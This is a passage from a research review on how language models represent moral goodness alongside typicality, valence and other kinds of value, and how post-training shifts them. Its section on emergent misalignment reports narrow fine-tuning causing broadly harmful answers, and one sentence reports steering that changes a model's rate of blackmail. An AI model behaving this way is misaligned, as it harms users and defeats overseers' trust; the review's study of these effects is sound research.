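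It is less clear how this influence works. Ordinary directional ablation, which removes the moral component, did not reliably change even the moral ratings. The researchers therefore used "double ablation", which reverses the component by subtracting it twice. They say they do not know why ordinary ablation worked less well.

A simple model shows what each operation should do. Suppose that

price rating = pP + mM + other influences

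where P is the real price, M is the morality of the act, and the three terms are uncorrelated. Before the intervention, the ratings had a correlation of about 0.20 with price and 0.73 with morality. Removing the moral term would leave 1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.47 of the variance, which would raise the correlation with price to 0.20 / √0.47 ≈ 0.29. Reversing it would change m to −m. The ratings would then be wrong in the opposite way, with expensive objects in bad scenes, but no more accurate overall.

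| | Correlation with real price | Correlation with morality |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Predicted after complete removal | 0.29 | 0 |
| Predicted after complete reversal | 0.20 | −0.73 |
| Observed after double ablation | 0.55 | Not reported |

Neither prediction fits the result. One likely reason is that the direction carries only part of the moral information. If it carried half, single ablation would halve the moral influence and double ablation would cancel it. The moral ratings support this explanation. A complete reversal would have changed their correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to −0.92, but it fell only to 0.68, so much of the moral information must have reached the answer by other routes.

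Partial removal still cannot explain an increase to 0.55, because in this model even perfect removal gives a correlation of only 0.29. Starting from the main experiment's correlation of 0.30 would raise that limit only to 0.44. The moral content may therefore do more than add to the price rating. Perhaps it also weakens the influence of price, so that reducing it would make price matter more. Choosing the best layer may also have exaggerated the gain.

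If activations do not centre on zero along the moral direction, reversal also shifts every sentence by the same large amount, which could change how the model interprets the question. Replacing each sentence's moral projection with the average over all sentences would avoid this shift, since it removes only the differences in morality. Reversing random directions would show how much any disturbance of this size affects the ratings. Reporting the missing correlation with morality would also help, since it should be close to zero if the operation removed the moral differences and negative if it reversed them.

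Even if the method proves reliable, it would be a poor way to correct price estimates. The researchers warn that suppressing moral information could harm a model's behaviour in other ways.

### A possible link to emergent misalignment

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya suspect that value entanglement also explains emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. If different kinds of value already lie close together in a model, training that reverses one could reverse the others too. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya say they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

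A moral readout can look unaffected by grammar across a set of sentences and still shift when training pushes the model along the grammatical direction. In the example with v and w, each unit of movement along the grammatical direction adds 0.30 to the moral projection. Such a shift is possible even though, in their ratings, morality distorts other kinds of value and not the other way round.

In the most relevant study, *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes but contain no harmful content. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 15.9 per cent of the original test questions on average. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect, and the pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B. Training a model on bad taste, which is not a moral fault, therefore seems to worsen its moral behaviour.

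However, unpopular tastes are also unusual, so the result could reflect a link between the atypical and the immoral rather than a link between two kinds of value. One commenter on Woodruff's post suggested training on tastes that are unpopular in general but normal where someone expresses them, such as on a forum for doom metal. That would separate the two explanations better. The model could also have learned to imitate someone who enjoys provoking people.

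The geometry gives mixed support for a shared value axis. Soligo (2025) reports cosines above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different bad datasets, and finds that removing one direction could realign several of these models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a cosine of 0.80 between the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes. But when they rewrote the same tastes as code, the cosine with the medical direction fell to −0.12. If both datasets moved the model along one shared axis, the format should not have mattered so much.

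Causal evidence from Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced that rate to 1.30 per cent, while ablating the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 per cent.

Other findings from the same study fit the hypothesis better. The closer a question's activations in the original model were to those of the training data, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the narrow training predict how aligned the answers will be afterwards. Both results suggest that the spread depends on structure already in the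 model, as the hypothesis requires. They don't show that this structure is a set of value directions, since questions can also be close in topic or format.

The main rival explanation is that the model learns what kind of person is speaking. Betley and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Poor code quality alone therefore does not seem to be enough to cause the misbehaviour, and the apparent intention behind the code matters too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the effect to a "misaligned persona" feature.

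*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf had the untrained model read identical responses after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding them to the untrained model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

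This is strong causal evidence, but it does not rule out a value axis. A reckless speaker is also a worse one, so the directions could represent how good the speaker is rather than who the speaker is. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, so it is hard to tell whether it blocked the spread of misalignment or just the original learning. The security-course control also did not fully replicate. In Nadaf's own training runs, the "educational" code led to misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the ordinary insecure code.

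Li and colleagues also have evidence against a general change of persona. When they told models to act evil, harmfulness had almost no consistent relation to distance from the training data, unlike in models with emergent misalignment.

Good behaviour may spread in the same way. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* reports preliminary results in which training on well-aligned answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. Either a shared value axis or a single representation of moral character would explain both results, because neither experiment involves a non-moral kind of value.

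A direct test would compare models that differ in entanglement before training. Price ratings had a correlation with morality of 0.89 in OLMo 3.1 32B and −0.03 in GPT-OSS 120B, so these two would be a natural pair. Researchers could train both on harmless but badly wrong price estimates, then check their moral behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, moral behaviour should deteriorate more in OLMo. Several pairs would be necessary, since these two models also differ in many other ways.

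## Whether moral goodness is more than positive feeling

A direction fitted to good and bad acts may represent something other than moral goodness. Kind acts are usually pleasant to read about and cruel ones upsetting, so the direction may represent valence. It may also represent general approval, whether of an honest witness or a ripe strawberry, or only whether a text concerns a moral matter. Typicality could relate differently to each of these. For example, atrocities are both upsetting and rare, while moral matters such as keeping a promise come up every day. Comparing a goodness direction with a typicality direction therefore requires knowing what the goodness direction represents, which several studies from 2026 have tried to determine.

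### Six moral directions and what they share

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted a separate probe to each of six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, grammar and topic. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had a mean cosine of 0.26 with one another, about twelve times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors of the same dimension. If each direction is the sum of a shared component and a perpendicular part of its own, the shared component accounts for 26 per cent of each direction's squared length.

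The choice of neutral sentences can create such an overlap where none exists. Reblitz-Richardson showed this by fitting probes to six non-moral properties: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The mean cosine between probes was 0.013 when each property had its own matched neutral sentences, but 0.53, twice the moral figure, when all six shared one set of 40 neutral statements.

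A simplified calculation with differences of means shows why. Let c₁ and c₂ be the average activations for sentences with two unrelated properties, and n the average for the shared neutral set. Suppose that all three are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

(c₁ − n)·(c₂ − n) = n·n = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2. Both directions subtract the same neutral statements, so anything peculiar to those statements makes the directions look alike. With separate neutral sets n₁ and n₂, also perpendicular, the inner product is 0. Matching each neutral sentence to its partner also cancels out their common topic.

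A shared neutral set therefore does not explain the moral figure of 0.26. It is less clear that the shared component is moral. The six foundations are all moral concerns, and any six related subjects might share a component, whereas tense and topic have little to do with each other. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that emotional charge could still explain the result, and says the missing control is a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners. Sentiment was only one of the six non-moral properties, so the existing control cannot show whether different kinds of emotional content share an axis.

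Even if the shared component reflects only moral content, it may not represent goodness. The probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so sentences about a rescue and a betrayal could have the same projection.

The directions also depend heavily on the dataset. Reblitz-Richardson fitted new ones in OLMo-2 7B to short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The original and new care directions had a cosine of 0.19, and the cosines for the other foundations were between 0.07 and 0.21. Within the new dataset, directions for different foundations had mean cosines of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Changing the dataset therefore changed a direction more than changing the foundation did. The high cosines within the new dataset may partly reflect the small sample of five scenarios per foundation. They may also reflect the use of a single neutral set for all foundations,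 which had produced a cosine of 0.53 between directions for unrelated properties.

Breaches of social convention are a better contrast than neutral text because they are also wrong in some sense. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used this contrast to find directions for five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In the seven base models, every direction separated the relevant posts to some extent, but the minimum reported AUROC was only 0.55. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

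Steering along these directions changed answers to a questionnaire about moral values roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. The questionnaire measures how much weight a respondent gives to values such as care and loyalty, not whether a particular act is good. The contrast with social conventions also doesn't fully remove emotion, since cruelty is usually more upsetting than bad manners.

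### A direction for better and a direction for moral

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated whether something is good from which standard applies to it. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one phrase is better than the other. In some pairs it is better by a moral standard, in others by a different norm, and in the rest there is no conduct to judge. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the main set, and 227 pairs remained. The researchers later added the last group in the table, which language models checked.

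| Kind of pair | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
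| Descriptive, about a thing | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |
| Descriptive, about a person | 58 | Winning / losing the raffle at a village fair |

The researchers call the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs "normative". They call another set "descriptive", which is misleading because those pairs are not neutral. The 40 main descriptive pairs are noun phrases about a thing or situation, and the two versions in each pair differ in how good it is. These pairs therefore test whether a direction for moral goodness also responds to good harvests and good strawberries.

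Fourteen Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters, completed each phrase after "is" or "is morally". The score was the total probability of 14 favourable words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones.

To find a stance direction, Liga and colleagues took activations three quarters of the way through the layers and subtracted the average for the worse versions from the average for the better ones. The directions from moral pairs and from normative pairs had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. The normative direction was fitted partly to examples about tidy hedges and party manners, but adding it made every model's evaluations more favourable for moral pairs, including those about cruelty to a child, as well as for normative and descriptive pairs. The shift was between 40 and 240 per cent of the usual gap between the better and worse versions.

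The category direction is the average for the moral phrases minus the average for the normative ones. Both kinds include equal numbers of better and worse versions, so category and stance are uncorrelated in the data. A typicality study would need the same balance. Adding the category direction made all 14 models more likely to describe a phrase as a matter of morality. However, adding it to the prompts that ended in "is" made every kind of evaluation less favourable, perhaps because people mention morality more often to condemn than to praise. Changing one property therefore still affects the other, even though the two are distinct in the data and have different directions.

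The models distinguish moral matters from others by more than topic. The researchers also wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin 90 per cent of the time. The distinction has only a small effect on the models' verdicts. In eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, removing or exchanging a direction for moral words reduced the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent, and in seven of them this reduction was larger than for other pairs.

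Evidence from attention heads also suggests that moral judgement mostly uses general mechanisms. The ten heads that the researchers identified as moral in each model accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral and normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it). Their share was about a fifth larger for normative pairs than for descriptive pairs about things. Without the word "morally", this difference disappeared when the descriptive pairs were about people. The heads therefore seem to respond more strongly when a phrase involves a person, even if nobody has done anything right or wrong.

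The stance direction may not represent only goodness. It comes from the last token before an evaluative word, so it may partly represent the word the model is about to produce. The Valence-Assent Axis has the same problem. A choice between options labelled A and B avoids evaluative words, but the researchers used this test on the heads rather than the direction. Removing those heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24 per cent, against 5 per cent for random heads, but it had a larger effect than every random set in only six of the 14 models.

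Typicality is the other possible confounder. People usually greet their hosts and comfort crying children, so the morally better version is often also the more typical one. Matching the phrases for length and structure does not prevent this.

### Rules and consequences

People can judge an act by whether it follows a rule or by its effects, and a model might represent these as two kinds of moral goodness. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three chat models whether actions were acceptable, either "given" a stated rule or "considering the outcomes". One direction tracked how the question was framed, and another tracked whether the benchmark labelled the action acceptable. The correlation between projections onto the two directions was below 0.04 in absolute value in every model. This low correlation does not establish that the directions are orthogonal, as Shi describes them.

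The verdict direction is unlikely to represent only the answer the model is about to give. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for this direction matched every label in the benchmark test, although the model's own answers were correct only 61 per cent of the time. A perfect score on moral questions is suspicious, and the probe may have learned differences in wording between the benchmark's acceptable and unacceptable items.

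The evidence for the framing direction is even weaker. Its probe was right on 19 of 32 newly written questions (59.4 per cent), which is consistent with guessing, while a simple keyword search was right on 75 per cent. Adding the direction also made "acceptable" more likely for both framings, whatever the correct verdict, and ablating it had almost no selective effect. Shi claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is posed. The study therefore doesn't show that goodness by rules and goodness by consequences have separate directions.

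### Which positive feeling

The term "valence" is ambiguous. Williams cites a distinction in psychology between affective valence, which is how pleasant one's own state is, and semantic valence, which is stored knowledge about how good or bad something is. A direction that separates happy stories from sad ones could reflect semantic valence alone.

This distinction is central to the debate over whether language models have functional valence, which means states that play the same causal role as pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model is conscious. Williams accepts that models have internal states that track how good or bad a situation is, but argues that important parts of the role remain untested. Pain, for example, motivates an animal to end the pain itself as well as avoid its cause. Feelings also belong to someone, but Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that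 the same emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent the feelings of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. The directions therefore look more like knowledge about emotions than like the model's own feelings.

Some of the studies that Williams reviews suggest that valence differs from other kinds of goodness. The main axis of variation among Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 emotion directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the emotions' pleasantness. But steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made the model less likely to resort to blackmail, while steering toward "desperate" made it more likely, so pleasantness alone did not determine how well the model behaved. Han and colleagues found another axis by training a small Qwen model to navigate a maze with rewards and penalties. They interpret it as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.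 This axis had a cosine of 0.12 with the valence axis, so the directions for doing well and feeling good are largely different, at least as these studies measured them.

Models from different developers seem to represent semantic valence in similar ways. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* applied its nine-story method to 14 models with 560 million to 32 billion parameters. The resulting axes correlated at 0.995 on average within the Qwen3 family and at 0.585 across families. Three older small models had no clear axis. Different models don't share a coordinate system, so these correlations presumably compare how the models score the same material. They show that the models rank it similarly, but not that all of them contain the same direction.

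Removing this axis from Qwen3-4B barely affected the earlier test on film reviews, where the AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. Yet the axis alone had an AUROC of 0.832 on the same task. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC corresponds to a separation between the two groups in standard deviations, and the squares of independent separations add up. Here the separations are 1.36 for the axis and 1.89 for the full probe. If the axis carried evidence found nowhere else, removing it would leave

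√(1.89² − 1.36²) ≈ 1.31

or an AUROC of about 0.82. The observed 0.907 means that other directions duplicate nearly everything the axis contributes. A direction can therefore carry a property without being its only carrier.

Removing a model's valence axis is not enough to isolate moral goodness. If a probe can still tell good acts from bad ones afterward, it could be using valence that remains in the model. Safer evidence would come from acts whose moral value and pleasantness disagree, such as a painful donation or an enjoyable betrayal. If a direction fitted to ordinary examples ranks the donation above the betrayal, it represents more than positive feeling.

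## How training mixes the typical with the approved

A model's training, like a dataset, can make typicality and goodness look alike. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and often continues with preference optimisation, where it learns to give answers that raters prefer.

Post-training could tie typicality to goodness in two ways. If raters prefer familiar text, a model gets more reward for typical answers. If raters reward proper conduct, the model's predictions of what people do may shift toward what people should do. Post-training can't be the only source of such links, because base models already entangle different kinds of value.

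### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the response does its task, π_ref is the probability that a base model gives it, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters reward probability for its own sake. Strictly speaking, this term measures likelihood rather than typicality.

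To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then tested whether the more likely response was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more likely than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time.

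Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more likely under a base model. The estimate of α could therefore partly reflect real differences in quality. This problem is worse in the evidence from four other datasets. Raters preferred the more likely response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but the responses in each pair were not matched for correctness, and in one dataset the rater was GPT-4.

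Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to vary likelihood while holding quality fixed. They wanted pairs of stories by the same model, Zephyr, that were equally good but not equally predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable but also damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". The researchers read eight pairs, produced by this and another method, without knowing which story in each was more predictable. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers had chosen four of them for their unusually wide gaps in predictability. Still, raters who choose likely text may often be rewarding coherence.

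A reward model, a network trained to predict raters' preferences, could also learn to favour one language model's style, which need not be typical of human writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward rises when a response is more likely under one particular language model than under others. It warns that reward models may favour the recognisable style of the models that wrote much of their training data.

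### From a slight preference to repeated answers

Preference optimisation usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible model multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β). The likelihood term in the reward then becomes an extra power of the base probability:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

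Among equally good responses, only the first factor varies. Any γ above 1 widens the gaps in probability between them, so the trained model favors the responses that the base model was already more likely to give. This matters most for tasks with many good answers, such as telling a joke. Suppose that two jokes are equally good and the base model is twice as likely to tell the first as the second. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the trained model is about 100 times as likely to tell the first as the second (2^6.7 ≈ 104). Zhang and colleagues use this mechanism to explain mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving much the same answer.

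The formula can't use their estimate of α directly, though. They estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula needs the log probability of the whole response, which is a sum over all its tokens. For responses of n tokens, the exponent should be

γ = 1 + α/(nβ)

For a 20-token joke, this gives γ ≈ 1.29, which makes the first joke 2.4 times as likely as the second instead of 100 times. For a 200-token answer, γ is only 1.03. The measured preference may be real, but it seems too weak to cause severe mode collapse by this mechanism alone.

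The timing of the loss of variety also points to causes other than biased ratings. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems, and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference optimisation, so more than half of the variety was lost before the model was trained on any preference ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini saw a similar pattern in Zephyr's stories. Scored with an unrelated base model, the stories were 24.9 per cent less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation did not add to the drop. The example answers used for fine-tuning could also reflect a taste for familiar text, but that would be a different mechanism from biased ratings.

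Training data also affects how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same sequence of methods but different data lost different amounts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more varied than the human data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

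### What survives the loss of variety

A model that gives repetitive answers may still represent how common the alternatives are. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several responses and a probability for each. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large text collection (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12). With ordinary prompts, models kept naming a few states such as California and Texas. On the poem task, verbalized sampling kept the fully trained Tulu model's score at around 30 per cent.

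Asking for several answers may provide much of the benefit of verbalized sampling. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 with the same three prompts. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed about as well as a plain request for all the answers. With either method, models could still produce varied answers after training.

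Writing more predictably also does not seem to give a model a stronger preference for predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini had versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr from each stage of training choose the better of two stories. If post-training had taught the models to value familiar text, the later versions should have favoured the more predictable story more strongly. The estimated preference grew by less than one percentage point from the base model to any post-trained version, although the data could not exclude growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

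The stories in each pair came from different training stages, so a preference for stories from later stages could have hidden a preference for less predictable ones, or the reverse. The result also covers only two families of small models. But what a model tends to produce and what it rates highly can evidently change by different amounts.

These results do not establish how a model represents typicality and goodness. A model could give the same answers using two separate quantities or a single blend, as with GPT-4's glubbing samples, so a bias in the rewards or the text does not show that the directions have merged.

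### From what people do to what they should do

Even raters with no typicality bias would pull a model's answers away from what is common. With α = 0, the formula becomes π_ref · exp(r_true/β), which has the same form as the formula for the first number that comes to people's minds. Suppose a base model, continuing a story about an awkward dinner, has the guest lie with probability 0.6 and tell the truth with probability 0.4. If raters give the truthful version 0.2 more reward and β is 0.1, the odds of honesty rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the trained model has the guest tell the truth 83 per cent of the time. That figure would badly overestimate people's honesty if it were used to forecast human behaviour.

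This doesn't have to happen when someone explicitly asks for a forecast, since raters may reward an accurate statement that most guests would lie. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting people. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. They gave each model the rules of a game and the moves so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with people's actual choices and counted how often each kind of model had the higher correlation.

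| Setting | Human choices | Base model fits better | Aligned model fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may mislead | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | about 30,000 | 28 | 62 |

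In a matrix game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose one of two options and a table gives the payoffs. In the first four settings, which usually last several rounds, the base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers excluded the other 245 possible comparisons because one of the models gave too little probability to the available decisions or because neither predicted people well.

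The base models still won by about five to one in controls that gave both models the same plain text or the same chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, they won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a human would do, so the aligned models didn't lose simply because they gave the move they would make themselves. The aligned models succeeded in one-shot games and lotteries, which also rules out a general loss of ability.

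Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a "normative bias", which could mean a bias towards what is morally good or towards what is strategically rational. They suggest that raters reward cooperative and fair behaviour, but their direct evidence concerns Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which is strategically rational but which raters would be unlikely to call fair. The higher correlation is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards moral goodness.

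The measure of fit also does not detect the simplest kind of normative bias, because adding a constant to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. A model that overestimated the chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points in every round would score as well as the same model without this error.

Another explanation is that base models make better use of a player's earlier moves. In the first round of bargaining, when there are no earlier moves to use, aligned models won 61 to 32. They were also slightly ahead in the first round of the negotiation and buying games. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. Shapira and colleagues say they don't know which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage. Predicting the next move from a long record is close to what base models learn to do, so some of the advantage may have nothing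 to do with approval.

A much larger comparison suggests that post-training makes models worse at predicting people in many settings besides games. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability that models assigned to each person's actual response. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison and in every type of experiment. The average difference for instruction-tuned models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

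Post-trained models often give nearly all the probability to one answer, which this measure penalises heavily when a person chooses another. Binz and colleagues found that this was not the only cause, because the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less well. Approval of good conduct can't be the only cause either. One of the areas with the largest differences was the psychology of language, where tasks include deciding whether "seaplane" is an English word. In one example, a participant wrongly said it wasn't. A model trained to be correct would tend not to predict that mistake, even though the mistake has nothing to do with morality.

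Post-training can improve a model's predictions of people. Training on people's responses in such experiments made Centaur better at predicting them, even on new tasks. The effect of post-training on norms also differs between assistants. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms.

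### Asking what is right and what people do

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what people usually do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of). *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests whether models keep the two apart when someone asks about each directly. In its scenarios, a person witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit is anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered "Yes" or "No" to three separate questions:

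- **Injunctive norm:** "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- **Descriptive norm:** "Do people report it in that situation?"
- **The model's own choice:** "Do you report it in that situation?"

The models answered "Yes" to the first and third questions more than 90 per cent of the time on average, but to the second only about half the time. When the witness's best friend had committed a serious burglary, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that people do not report it, because loyalty may override the impulse to do so. The models' predictions depended much more on the culprit's relationship to the witness than their moral judgements did.

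The models can give different answers about what is and what ought to be, just as GPT-4 could report an average without the shift toward the ideal in its samples. The models' own choices matched their answers about what ought to be. One would expect this pattern if post-training changed what a model does more than what it can report about people.

The figure of one half is the share of prompts to which a model answered "Yes", not an estimate of how many people report crimes. A model that expected 60 per cent of witnesses to report each crime could answer "Yes" every time. The study's human check doesn't establish accuracy either, because the four annotators judged whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported, which is an injunctive question. A model could therefore give clearly different answers to the two questions and still overestimate how well people behave.

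The gap also varies widely between models. In a further test of four post-trained OLMo models, the share of "Yes" answers to questions about what is right ranged from 72 percentage points above the share for questions about what people do to 17 points below it. The test didn't include the corresponding base models, so it can't show whether post-training widened or narrowed the gap. It also can't show whether the two norms have separate directions inside the model, because it recorded only answers.

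## Typicality and goodness measured in the same model

A search of research preprints found no study that extracts both a typicality direction and a goodness direction from one model, and so no published figures for the angle between them, how cleanly each can be read, or how removing one affects judgements of the other. The search may have missed a study that uses different terms, such as "normality" and "approval". The closest studies replace at least one of the two properties with something easier to measure, such as pleasantness, text rarity or grammaticality.

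### Plausible events and pleasant sentences

The vector that Lepori and colleagues built from probable and improbable events is the best candidate so far for something like a typicality direction. In their fourth study, they tested what else this vector tracks by projecting sentences onto it and correlating the projections with people's ratings of the same sentences.

The ratings came from three collections. In the first, people rated how probable the event was in each sentence that Lepori and colleagues had used to build the vectors. In the second, people ranked 12 sentences by how probable the events were. In the third, by Tuckute and colleagues, people rated 2,000 short, varied sentences from 1 to 7 on ten properties. These include how easy the sentence is to picture, how grammatical it is, how likely people think they are to encounter it, and its valence, meaning how far it made them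 feel "happy, pleased, content, and/or hopeful".

On average across the models, projections on the probable–improbable vector correlated very well with rated event likelihood and less well with every other property, including valence. The improbable–impossible vector was harder to interpret because its projections correlated with event likelihood, ease of imagining, making sense and grammaticality.

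This is mildly encouraging for separability, but the comparison favours event likelihood. The likelihood ratings cover the sentences that Lepori and colleagues used to build the vector, whereas the valence ratings cover unrelated sentences, so the high correlation with likelihood is unsurprising. A fairer test would have people rate both properties for the same new sentences.

Valence is also a poor substitute for moral goodness, especially in a varied collection where many sentences may not describe anyone's conduct. A correlation can also be zero when two variables have a strong relationship that isn't a straight line. Suppose acts have goodness levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their typicality is 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 because very good and very bad acts are both rare. Goodness completely determines typicality in this example, but the correlation between them is zero.

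Nor does a low correlation predict what steering would do. Suppose a typicality direction and a valence direction have a cosine of 0.5, and that typicality and valence are uncorrelated in the sentences. If the sentences vary three times as much in typicality as in valence, the correlation between valence and the projection on the typicality direction is

0.5 / √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.16

Each unit of steering along the typicality direction would add half a unit to the projection on the valence direction, so the overlap is not negligible. Lepori and colleagues steered with their vectors but did not measure whether the completions became more or less pleasant.

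### Rare wording and rare acts

The appendix to *Value Entanglement* includes another indirect test. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya considered whether models might give low grammar ratings to sentences about immoral acts because immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual. If so, the models would be responding to rarity rather than confusing two kinds of goodness.

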